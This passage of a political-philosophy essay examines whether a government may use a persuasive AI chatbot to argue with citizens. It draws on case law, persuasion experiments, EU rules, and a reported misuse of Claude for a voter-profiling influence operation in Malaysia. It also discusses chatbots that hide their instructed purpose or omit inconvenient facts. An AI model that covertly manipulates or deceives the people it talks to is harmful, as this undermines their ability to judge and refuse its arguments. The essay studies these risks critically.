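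Courts disagree about how much place matters. The home is central to the American cases, but Kokkinakis won even though he had talked his way into someone's living room. Phones make the question harder because people keep them close at home, at work and in bed. The home was special in *Frisby* because people there have nowhere further to retreat to, but a user who can silence a chatbot can retreat from it anywhere.

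Mrs Kyriakaki's lack of religious education and Mrs Zounara's failing marriage made them more vulnerable to persuasion, but neither was enough to make it improper. However, Kokkinakis had no record of Mrs Kyriakaki's weaknesses when he knocked on her door. The department may have medical files, debts and a divorce on record, and its software could learn that people are easier to persuade in the month after they lose a job. Contacting them then for that reason would be close to the improper pressure on "people in distress or need" that the European court had in mind. Leaving vulnerable people out of the programme would avoid this, but officials would first have to decide who was vulnerable, and Judge Pettiti's warning applies to that decision too.

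Deceit mattered mainly to the dissenting judges. Mrs Kyriakaki said she would not have let the couple in if they had told her they were Jehovah's Witnesses, and Judge Martens dismissed their concealment as at worst "a trivial lie". That may be true of a fifteen-minute visit, where the truth soon becomes obvious. A chatbot that presented itself as a neutral information service could hide its purpose for much longer, and people who don't know it is trying to persuade them can't decide whether to let it continue.

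Most of these judgments, including some that reached opposite results, took into account whether the listener could leave. A chatbot with a working stop button that people can use without penalty would therefore probably pass all of these tests when the listener is a citizen who doesn't depend on the department, even if it shifted opinions far more than Kokkinakis ever did. Persistence also seems to be acceptable as long as the listener can end it, since Mrs Zounara's months of visits did not count as improper pressure but airman Kokkalis's weekly conversations did.

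These cases are a limited guide because nearly all the speakers were private. Even the air force officers were speaking for their church, not the air force. Judges had to weigh each listener's interests against the speaker's freedom of religion or expression. A government department has no such freedom, so courts might reasonably allow it less room to persuade than they gave Kokkinakis. Judge Martens's main reason for leaving missionaries alone, that the state should not interfere between two citizens, does not apply when the state is one of the parties. However, the European court was deciding whether Greece had gone too far in punishing persuaders, not whether a listener could have forced Greece to stop trying to persuade him.

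The nearest European precedent for the state as speaker concerns schools. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), parents objected to compulsory sex education. The court found for Denmark, but held that a state must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not aim to indoctrinate pupils against their parents' convictions. The department's chatbot would have trouble meeting that standard, because it argues for one side and leaves out inconvenient facts. Much democratic persuasion might also fail it, including some speeches and monuments that nobody finds oppressive. But the rule protects parents whose children have to be in the classroom, so it would apply more naturally to an AI tutor in a compulsory lesson than to a chatbot that an adult can turn off.

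## What is lost when the state argues with each citizen in private

A stop button lets the man end his own conversations with the department, but it does not show him what the chatbot tells his neighbours, or show them what it tells him. Steps 2 and 3 of the critic's case concern the ability to avoid the state's argument, think about it and answer it. One man may keep enough of that ability while the public as a whole loses some of it, because a public considers and answers its government mostly through newspapers, opposition parties and meetings. The people involved in these need to know what the government said.

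### What a public statement does

Suppose the department had built a monument to religious equality instead of a chatbot. Everyone who passed it would read the same inscription. If the inscription contained a mistake, a local historian could point it out in a letter to the newspaper. An opposition politician could ask in parliament why the monument cost so much, and the minister who approved it would have to reply. People who hated it could gather in front of it and see how many others agreed.

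The game theorist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the message and knows that everyone else knows it. People need common knowledge to act together, since few will turn up to a protest if they expect to be alone. A dissenter who closes the chatbot's window can't tell whether fifty people did the same or half a million.

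A public statement also reaches the people it defends, who might otherwise suspect the state of complicity. Fox gives the example of the Irish prime minister Enda Kenny's 2013 apology for the state's role in the Magdalene Laundries. If officials had instead visited everyone who thought the women deserved their treatment and privately changed their minds, they might have done some good, but they would not have apologised to the women. Similarly, followers of the religion hear none of the weekly conversations in which the state defends their right to vote.

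Privacy also lets the state use arguments that no minister could use in public. Suppose the software learns that the man relaxes when it tells him that followers of the religion rarely bother to vote, so letting them keep the vote changes very little. This might be true and might persuade him, but it treats their votes as harmless when the state is supposed to be saying that they have a right to vote. A minister could hardly say it with followers in the audience. Immanuel Kant proposed a test of this kind in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), by which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive publicity. Unlike a minister's speech, a private message may never be put to that test.

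Privacy may make it easier for the man to admit doubts, since his friends can't hear him, and it lets him change his mind without losing face. These are reasons to keep his half of the conversation private, but not the department's. Elections similarly combine a secret ballot with a public count.

### Checking a chatbot from outside

The United States government launched a chatbot on its America.gov website on 29 September 2026. It was built to help people find federal information, not to persuade them, but it is still a state talking to its own citizens. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the chatbot at first told people that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, contradicting President Trump. A day later, it answered the same question by saying it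 did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. It still contradicted his claim about record inflation. It was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and the White House did not immediately explain.

People noticed the change quickly because anyone could ask the same question and compare the answers. Senator Adam Schiff had already posted a screenshot of an earlier answer. This kind of checking works only if the chatbot gives everybody much the same answer. If it chose its arguments based on each citizen's file, a journalist who tried it would see only what it tells people like her. To see what it tells other people, she would have to fake details such as a tax record, which is harder than giving a false name.

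Publishing records of the conversations could repair some of this loss. A canvasser's doorstep talk leaves no record, but a chatbot can keep a complete transcript, so the department could in principle be more open than any human campaign has been.

| What publicity provides | Monument or speech | Private conversations | With published records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same message | Yes | No | No, but people can compare versions |
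| Press and opposition can check it | Yes | Only what citizens show them | Mostly, if the records are complete |
| Dissenters can find each other | Yes | No | They can learn how many they are, but not who |
| Officials answer for it | Yes | Only if someone complains | Yes, at least for general patterns |
| The people it defends can hear it | Yes | No | Yes, but late |

Transcripts are hard to publish, however. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations from their comparison of AI with expert humans, along with measurements computed from the rest. A UK AI Security Institute policy prevented them from sharing the remaining transcripts, which often contain personal data. Someone could also train more persuasive systems on transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed. Both problems would be worse for the department. The personal data would be citizens' political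 opinions, and the records most useful to critics studying how the chatbot persuades people would be equally useful to anyone who wanted to copy it.

Releasing a small sample would protect more people but miss rare faults. Suppose the chatbot makes a threat in one conversation out of 10,000, so that 100 people in a million receive one. A journalist who read 1,000 random transcripts would have about a 10% chance of finding a threat. She would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Software could search every transcript for threats, but the omission of an awkward fact is harder to detect because there is no text to search for. Someone would have to compare what the chatbot told different kinds of people, which requires knowing what the department knew about them. So publication isn't enough, and somebody outside the department would have to see the confidential part.

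### Campaign bots and foreign operations

American election campaigns have used conversational AI more openly for persuasion. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant from the company Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters whom the group had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, slightly under 1%. Taylor won easily, so even if the assistant persuaded half of those who replied, it almost certainly did not decide the race. Her campaign said, correctly, that it could not control outside groups, but this also meant that Taylor did not have to answer for messages sent on her behalf.

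The conversations inform the campaign as well as the voter. Convos tells its clients which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often, its co-founder told Deseret News (2026). The company worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than a hundred in 2026, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. A competitor, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, and that some people talked to its agent for hours. These figures come from companies with a product to sell. The companies said their clients preferred not to go public, partly to protect their methods and because they didn't know how voters would react. Outsiders therefore often can't tell that a campaign is holding such conversations, let alone read them. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that even if an AI gave her good information,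 she would have "no idea who's on the other side".

Republicans took this up faster than Democrats. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported a Republican operative's prediction that AI agents would soon phone voters to persuade them. But by October, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using chatbots to text voters, even though he described himself in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* as "personally pretty against AI".

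Foreign influence operations raise a separate problem, because a foreign operator has no duty to these citizens and usually hides its identity. The documented cases also rely more on fake accounts and fake news than on open conversation. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that an operator thought to be based in Turkey had used its Claude model to target voters in Malaysia. The operator created about 1,000 fake accounts on the social network X and an artificial news site, according to Tjekdet's Danish report *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026). The operator also used population data and past results to profile voters seat by seat. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had gained a foothold among real communities. A month later, OpenAI said it had caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns. The Russians had also used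 it to update their bosses, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Value democracy does not defend operations like these, since a state owes democratic persuasion to its own citizens and should do it in its own name. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) adds that the system covered all 222 Malaysian constituencies, and that the operator also unsuccessfully sought a contract with Malaysia's own communications regulator. A system that can profile voters in every constituency would work as well for their own government as for a foreign client.

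### Drowning out other voices

Brettschneider considered the worry that the state's "massive power" might make its speech overwhelming. Fox reports that he concluded (p. 152 of his book) that the objection fails as long as the state's voice does not drown out other voices.

The standard against drowning out other speakers can sensibly be understood to require that people still have a fair chance to hear the other side, and that the other side have a fair chance to answer. Merely forbidding the state to ban other speakers would add nothing, because value democracy already does that. But if the state could never speak more than its opponents do, schools would have to stop teaching equality whenever racists lacked the money to promote their own views.

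The department's volume of conversation looks overwhelming. A million 14-minute conversations a week take about 233,000 hours, enough to keep more than 5,800 people busy full-time. A dissenting group with 200 volunteers, each giving two hours a week, could hold about 1,700 such conversations. If people responded at the Wisconsin rate, the department's total would fall to about 2,100 hours, still about five times the volunteers' 400.

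But hours of talk are a poor measure of how much the department displaces other speakers. A loudspeaker can make a heckler inaudible, but a conversation with the chatbot leaves a dissenter's leaflet as readable as before. The chatbot and the leaflet compete for attention. A woman who spends half an hour a week on politics and gives the department 14 minutes has 16 left for everyone else. If she would otherwise have spent those 14 minutes watching football, the department has displaced nobody.

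I think the more serious threat to other voices is that they have nothing definite to answer.

When a president gives a speech, the opposition can reply the same evening to much the same audience. When the department gives a million people different arguments, its opponents don't know which ones to rebut or who heard them. A general reply would leave many of the arguments unanswered, since the man heard about taxes and the woman in his town heard about how people vote. Brettschneider's standard should cover this if its purpose is to let citizens hear both sides. On that view, a department could say a great deal without drowning anyone out if it published its arguments, but keeping them private might drown out its opponents even if it said much less.

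### The marketplace of arguments

Nobody can think of every argument on a subject, so people depend on others to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments" and hopes that it will offer a reasonably fair sample of the main arguments on each side. People need time and effort to produce an argument and get others to read it. AI removes most of that work, but only a few companies have the money and expertise to build the most capable systems. McKenna concludes that a few actors, even well-meaning ones, could determine which arguments the public comes across.

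His argument holds even if AI is no more persuasive than people. When he wrote, the evidence suggested that they were about equally persuasive, and the later experiments strengthen his case. It also holds even if everyone is able to resist, because people can weigh every argument they hear sensibly and still end up with a lopsided view if there are others they never hear.

Dissenters can use AI too, since McKenna's barrier applies to building a leading model, and renting one is cheap. Parsi was running a difficult race, and Deseret News notes that Zohran Mamdani used chatbots to organise volunteers in his campaign for mayor of New York, against establishment opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But a dissenting group with a model still lacks the state's access to listeners. It has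 no list of every citizen's phone number, no tax records and no public service that people have to use.

Citizens might also end up better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that conversations with AI increase political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. They point out that the benefit depends on what AI persuasion replaces. Even a one-sided chatbot, if accurate, would leave the man better informed than reading false rumours about the religion would, but it might not leave him better informed than a newspaper that reported both sides.

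The effect on the public can also differ from the effect on each person. Everyone might learn some true facts while fewer and fewer people know the case against the department's conclusion. McKenna discusses a similar worry, which he draws from Mill. A society can manage if many people don't understand the reasons for and against their opinions, but something has gone badly wrong if nobody does. McKenna isn't sure how seriously to take this worry, because it is unclear why having AI would make people stop arguing for themselves. The danger is smaller for equal citizenship, which has had plenty of public opponents, than for a technical policy that few people would study without being paid to.

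Equal access would still leave a good deal of power with the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The man in the example wants to take the vote away from a religious minority, a position that a developer is more likely to exclude than almost any other. The department could easily find a model to argue against him, while he might struggle to find a leading one to argue for him. So the reply that dissenters can use AI too may be least true of the people whose speech Brettschneider most wanted to protect.

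A private company doesn't owe him its help, any more than a newspaper owes him a column. But if officials had pressed the company to refuse him, that would come close to the indirect censorship that American courts forbid. He could also run an openly available model on his own computer, which would leave him worse equipped than the department but not silenced.

People other than developers can also affect what models say. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, published a question-and-answer page on his website after finding that chatbots gave voters only basic information about him. The chatbots then began to connect his personal history to his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Dishonest sources can benefit in a similar way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence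 Campaigns New Credibility* reports that, in the same year, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. Governments publish far more web pages than Lloyd does, so a department might influence what everyone's assistant says about equal citizenship without running a chatbot.

### Power that nobody has misused

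Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to the department even if it has behaved perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, roughly without having to take account of the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill and has to take care to keep it.

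Pettit counts both manipulation and coercion as interference, but giving someone honest reasons is neither, so a department that only argues honestly interferes with nobody. The objection must be that it could start manipulating people tomorrow, and that they would have trouble noticing. If the department employed thousands of canvassers, it would have to tell all of them to mislead people, and some would refuse or call a newspaper. With a chatbot, a few officials could alter every conversation overnight by changing one instruction.

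On Pettit's view, whether a state's power dominates its citizens depends on who controls that power. If any power open to misuse counted as domination, every state with an army would dominate its citizens simply by having one. A state can tax people without dominating them if they can contest its decisions on equal terms. The same would apply to the chatbot. If a court, a parliament or an independent inspector could see what it was doing and stop it, the department's use of this powerful tool would be checked.

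This objection covers a case that the drowning-out standard misses. A department that held only a few thousand conversations a year would not drown out other voices, but it might still dominate citizens if it had everyone's records, could expand the programme at any time and answered to nobody. Pettit's view also applies to the company that supplies the model, if that company could change what the chatbot argues without the department or the public finding out.

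### Whether harmless conversations can add up

Suppose every conversation is accurate, voluntary and easy to stop. If no single conversation is wrong, it may seem that a million of them can't be wrong either, because no participant has anything to complain about.

People who took no part in an exchange may still have a complaint about it. Suppose a rich woman buys every newspaper in a country, one at a time, each from a willing seller at a fair price. None of the sales wrongs the seller, but readers lose something, because they could put up with one biased newspaper while there were others to correct it.

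Votes add up in a similar way. Suppose that a country of ten million voters is about to hold a referendum on taking the vote away from followers of the religion, and that 51% are in favour. The department contacts all 5.1 million of them just before polling day, and 5% complete a conversation. If 48% of those people change sides, as opponents did in the comparison with expert humans, about 122,000 votes move and the proposal fails. No single conversation decided the result, and more than 97% of voters never spoke to the chatbot. (With the response rate from Wisconsin, only about 22,000 votes would move, and the proposal would pass. The 48% may also be too high for an opinion that people hold strongly.)

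Most readers will be glad that the proposal failed, and Brettschneider could say that the state had done its duty. A great speech might also have changed 122,000 votes, and nobody would call the result illegitimate for that reason. Campaigns would be pointless if persuading individual voters couldn't change the result. So the number of people persuaded can't be what is wrong.

The newspaper example suggests a better test, which is whether the conversations together remove what made each one harmless. One private conversation with an official does little damage because the man hears most arguments in public, where other people can challenge them. If private conversations with the state replaced much of that public argument, each would be as polite and accurate as before, but nobody would be well placed to correct the department when it was wrong. The substance-based limit would also be harder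 to enforce. A governing party that could save a minority's rights this way would be tempted to use the same method to win re-election, and outsiders might not find out until after the vote because the conversations were private.

### What agreement shows

Brettschneider wants citizens to agree with the values behind their rights. According to Fox, Brettschneider considers a state less legitimate, though not unjustified, when its values have little "congruence" with what its people believe. Fox finds him vague about why congruence matters. If the chatbot convinced most dissenters, congruence would rise, but it is doubtful that the state's legitimacy would rise as much.

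In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann described "the manufacture of consent" as an old art that had improved because its practitioners had begun to rely on analysis rather than rules of thumb. If a government department's chatbot persuades people of something, we can ask whether they would have agreed with the opposite conclusion if the department had told the chatbot to argue for that instead. If so, their agreement mostly reflects the department's choice. The effort spent persuading them is less revealing, because the campaigners who won women the vote also worked hard to persuade people, without manufacturing their consent.

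Experiments suggest that this is partly true of today's systems. In the Polish election study by Lin and colleagues, people's preferences differed by about ten points depending on which candidate the AI had supported. That gap is sizeable, but the AI's instructions still leave most of people's opinions unexplained. To measure the gap for equal citizenship, the department would have to make its chatbot argue against equal citizenship to some of the public, which value democracy would hardly allow.

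Widespread agreement can also be evidence that a conclusion is true, but only if people reach it somewhat independently. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this mathematically in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow one adviser with the same 60% chance, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Citizens who have talked to the same chatbot fall somewhere in between. Their loss of independence matters less for equal citizenship than for, say, pension reform, because, in Brettschneider's view, people's rights don't depend on what the majority believes.

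The losing side may not accept the agreement anyway. McKenna imagines health officials who use a chatbot to recommend a new vaccine. People who distrust the vaccine will distrust the chatbot as well, so it becomes one more thing to fight about. The officials' opponents could also dismiss every change of mind as the work of a machine, even when people had thought carefully and had good reasons.

The department may also overestimate how many people agree. Some will pretend to agree so that the chatbot stops arguing with them. If the department then announces that 80% of participants now support equal voting rights, the remaining dissenters may conclude that they are almost alone and keep quiet too. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used this kind of pretence to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell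 in 1989. Their citizens had hidden their opinions from one another as well as from the state. A secret ballot, or an anonymous survey by someone other than the department, would be a much better guide to what people think than what they tell its chatbot.

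## Rules that could keep state dialogue open to refusal

Brettschneider's means-based limit gives officials little guidance about the chatbot. A government would need more specific rules to run such a chatbot while leaving people free to reject its arguments. Eight proposals address the problems with the weekly conversations, but researchers have tested only a few of them.

| Rule | What it protects | Evidence |
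|---|---|---|
| Consent before contact | Avoiding the argument | Legal models, no experiment |
| One-step, permanent refusal | Ending the argument | Companion apps show how software can delay a goodbye |
| A cap on frequency | Time to think | Effects fade within months, but repetition is untested |
| Human speed and length | Time to weigh claims and reply | Removed the AI's lead over debaters |
| No link to benefits, policing or personal files | Refusing without fear | Court judgments |
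| Published instructions and auditable records | Knowing the purpose, and answering in public | Showing people the instructions halved persuasion |
| Disclosure of counterarguments | Judging the whole case | Older research on ordinary messages |
| Equal access for opponents | Hearing the other side | None |

### Contact, refusal and time to think

If the department needed consent, it could invite everyone but argue only with people who accepted, and would have to treat silence as a no. This rule would protect people who would rather avoid the argument but do little for those who accept. Everyone in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, and the AI still changed many of their minds.

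People should be able to refuse every political conversation the government might start with them by tapping once. If a refusal covered only one programme, a ministry could relaunch the same programme under another name. The chatbot should not respond to a refusal with a last argument, since companion apps use much the same tactic to keep people talking.

The European Union's regulation on political advertising contains a similar rule. If someone has used an automated setting to refuse the use of their data for political advertising, nobody may ask them again unless circumstances have changed substantially. They must also get an equivalent version of the online service without political advertising. This second requirement would be especially useful if the argument came through a general assistant, because the man could turn off the political content and still get help with his forms. A department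 shouldn't get the exception for changed circumstances, though, because it could cite every new election as a change.

A cap on frequency would be a precaution, since Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. With a yearly cap, the answer would matter much less, because little of the first conversation's effect would remain when the second began. Even if the second had its full effect on top of what remained, the man would be about 15 points from where he would otherwise have been, instead of 13.

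Limiting the AI to human speed and length has good experimental support, but the limit would be awkward to enforce. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to write short messages complied only loosely, some writing too much and others too little, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average was right. The limits also made the AI seem more human, by about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, so a department that slowed its chatbot would have more reason to remind people that the chatbot was not a person.

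### Files, instructions and opponents

People can refuse without fear only if the chatbot has no connection to their benefits, the police or their personal files. The department would lose little persuasive power by giving up the files. But this rule conflicts with letting people refuse permanently, because somebody has to keep a list of those who have refused, and officials could use it to identify probable dissenters.

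Requiring consent before contact solves most of this problem. If the department may talk only to people who have agreed, it needs to list only those people. Someone not on the list may be a dissenter or may have thrown the invitation away unread.

Published instructions and records would let outsiders check the department's arguments and answer them. The EU's advertising regulation requires organisations that use personal data to target online political advertising to publish a plain-language policy on how they do it. They must also keep records of their methods and tell recipients which groups they targeted, why, and whether AI was involved. Vetted researchers, journalists, election observers, civil society groups and political actors can request this information free of charge. A similar rule for the department would help its opponents without exposing anyone's conversation.

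The department could also offer a test version of the chatbot. A journalist could enter an invented citizen's details and see which arguments it produced, without having to fake a tax record. An inspector with confidential access would still need to check that the test version behaved like the real one.

Disclosing counterarguments could make a chatbot less persuasive, as officials may fear, but research on ordinary messages suggests that the effect depends on whether it also refutes them. In a 1999 review of earlier experiments, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and refuted opposing arguments were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised them without refuting them were somewhat less persuasive. So the department's chatbot might persuade no fewer people if it mentioned child benefit and explained why the benefit doesn't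 affect anyone's right to vote, although dialogue with an AI may work differently.

Equal access is the hardest rule for value democracy to accept, because the opponents in this case want to take away other people's votes. Brettschneider wants the state to withdraw subsidies from such groups, so he would probably not want it to fund a chatbot for them. But his example of the library with exclusive control of rare books suggests that the state may not deny them a resource they need to speak. A modest version of the rule would require the department to share its arguments with opponents in time for them to respond, and would forbid officials from pressuring AI companies to turn dissenters away.

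### Labels and instructions

Lawmakers have mostly chosen the simpler remedy of telling people they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this for chatbots since 2 August 2026. Experiments suggest that disclosure does little to reduce persuasion.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. This effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, which was not statistically significant, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The study tested single messages on subjects that few people had firm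 opinions about.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested AI labels with 1,500 British adults, who each talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Participants' views shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

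A third group saw the AI label along with the chatbot's purpose and instructions, and moved by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their minds. Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do therefore seems much more useful than just telling them it is an AI.

However, the instructions participants read included an order to hide the chatbot's purpose, which would make most people suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning the purpose from the effect of learning about the concealment, so a department that hid nothing might lose less influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to such a notice, which is a particular concern with a weekly chatbot. The notice may also have made people warier without making them better judges, in which case they may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones.

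In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book. About 61% of those who used an AI assistant chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search engine. Marking the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the AI's influence. The label may have been too vague, since people could learn from it that someone had an interest in the book but not that the assistant had instructions to promote it.

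*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated. But people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

A department therefore can't rely on an AI label to keep people free to reject its arguments. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions is better, and can be worthwhile even when it doesn't prevent persuasion. If the man has read the instructions and the chatbot still convinces him, he has much less to complain about.

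### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

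1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

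The department meets the condition about use. The ban covers public bodies as well as companies, but each member state decides whether to fine its own authorities.

Whether the chatbot uses a forbidden technique depends on its details. The Commission says manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities. Manipulation doesn't have to be intentional, so the department could not excuse itself by saying that the software had learned it. Being open about a technique would not always be enough either, because the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information, and the Commission notes that in consumer law even accurate information can mislead. A chatbot that left out child benefit might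 therefore count as deceptive, while one that mentioned it and showed its instructions probably would not.

The distortion condition can cover how people form opinions, as well as what they buy or do. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but they may consider the effect on one individual if the manipulation is personalized. The system must have impaired people's ability to decide, so changing many minds isn't enough to meet this condition.

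The harm condition probably puts the department outside the ban. The Commission mainly has physical, psychological, financial and economic harm in mind, and a man who comes to accept his neighbours' right to vote suffers none of these. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. By the same reasoning, a state could probably send subliminal messages in favour of equal citizenship without breaking Article 5(1)(a), though it might break other laws. Brettschneider rules out subliminal methods however good the cause, so value democracy is stricter than the AI Act on this point.

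The Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by how open the persuader is. A lawful persuader explains the system's objectives and how it works, gives accurate and relevant information, and helps people evaluate it. Free consent and compliance with data protection law also count in the persuader's favour. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses.

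All this fits the eight rules well, but the Commission adds that persuasion aligns both parties' interests, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. That may be a sensible test for a shop, but not for democratic persuasion, because the man should respect his neighbours' rights whether or not he gains from it.

These guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission itself wants the ban read narrowly. Recent amendments have not broadened it. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new bans in Article 5, which took effect on 2 December, concern non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The high-risk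 duties may not help much even after they take effect. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) argues that even targeted political advertising hardly fits the Act's narrow definition of a high-risk system.

### Political advertising rules

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The regulation would restrict the department much more than the AI Act does. An organisation may target online political advertising with personal data only if it collected the data from the person concerned and has their explicit, separate consent. It may not profile people using sensitive data, such as their religion or political opinions. The department's chatbot selects arguments using government records and the man's opinions,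 so it would probably break nearly all of these rules.

But these rules probably don't cover a government department's chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. It also exempts official information from public authorities, unless they design it to influence a vote or legislation. A department might lose that exemption just before a referendum, but it would still be using a chatbot rather than an advertisement.

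European law therefore leaves a state fairly free to use AI to argue with its citizens, as long as it does so openly and its claims are true. Data protection law limits which records the state may use, but neither the AI Act nor the advertising regulation clearly stops the state from starting the same argument every week. A government that wanted the eight rules would have to adopt most of them itself.

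### When only the state follows the rules

A department could comply with weak rules and still put pressure on people. It could label the chatbot as AI, get people's consent through a box they tick when opening an online tax account, and then write to them every week. To prevent this, the law would have to require separate consent for political conversations and let people withdraw it without losing anything else.

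Strict rules could put the state at a disadvantage against groups that follow none of them. A hate group doesn't have to ask for consent, write slowly or show anyone its instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot shifted people's views about twice as much when they had not seen its purpose and instructions. A state that discloses both might therefore have about half as much influence per conversation as a group that hides them and uses the same software.

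Some of the rules could apply to everyone. A law could require any chatbot that contacts people uninvited to state its purpose and to stop when asked. It would not punish any viewpoint, so it could be consistent with value democracy. Unlike California's law on workplace meetings, it would not single out political speech. Foreign operators and determined lawbreakers would ignore it, as they ignore other laws.

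Other rules should bind only the state, because a hate group can't consult tax records or withhold benefits. The state can also protect minorities through courts, schools and the police, so it doesn't have to win every private argument. Brettschneider accepts that respecting citizens may make the state less effective.

These replies do not fully answer the objection. If a hate group were about to win a referendum with hidden chatbots, a minority could lose its vote because the rules had halved the state's influence. Officials would want an emergency exception, but the governing party would probably decide what counted as an emergency. If the state has to relax any rules, it should start with the limits on speed and length. People who can leave can protect themselves from a fast, fluent chatbot, but even a slow one could wear them down if they had no way to make it stop.

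Brettschneider advises the state to be convincing, but he puts citizens' freedom to reject its argument first, so his advice does not count against the rules. The state could still be convincing under them. The slowed AI did as well as coached champion debaters. The chatbot whose instructions people could read moved them by 6.3 points, close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved in the comparison with AI. These two figures are only roughly comparable, because the issues differed and the 6.3 was not measured against a neutral chat.

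### People who ask for the argument

The limits on persuasive strength make less sense when a citizen starts the conversation. Suppose a student has a debate tomorrow and asks the department's chatbot for the strongest case for equal voting rights. It would be silly to make her wait a minute and a half for each 50-word reply. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people willingly seek persuasion, for instance from a weight-loss coach. The student can't complain that the state pursued her, and the state has no good reason to give her a weaker case than it could.

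She should therefore be able to waive the limits on speed, length and frequency, but not the publication of the instructions or the auditing of records, because those rules also protect other people. Her request covers only the conversation she asked for, so the department may not treat it as permission to write to her every week. Someone who opens the chatbot because his benefit depends on it hasn't volunteered.

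A department that only waited for requests would mostly hear from people who already agreed with it, which would defeat much of the purpose of democratic persuasion. It could still send everyone a single invitation and state in it what the chatbot argues for. Most dissenters would probably ignore the invitation, but a few might accept out of curiosity or a wish to win the argument. They would be volunteers too, and the chatbot may give them its best case until they tell it to stop.
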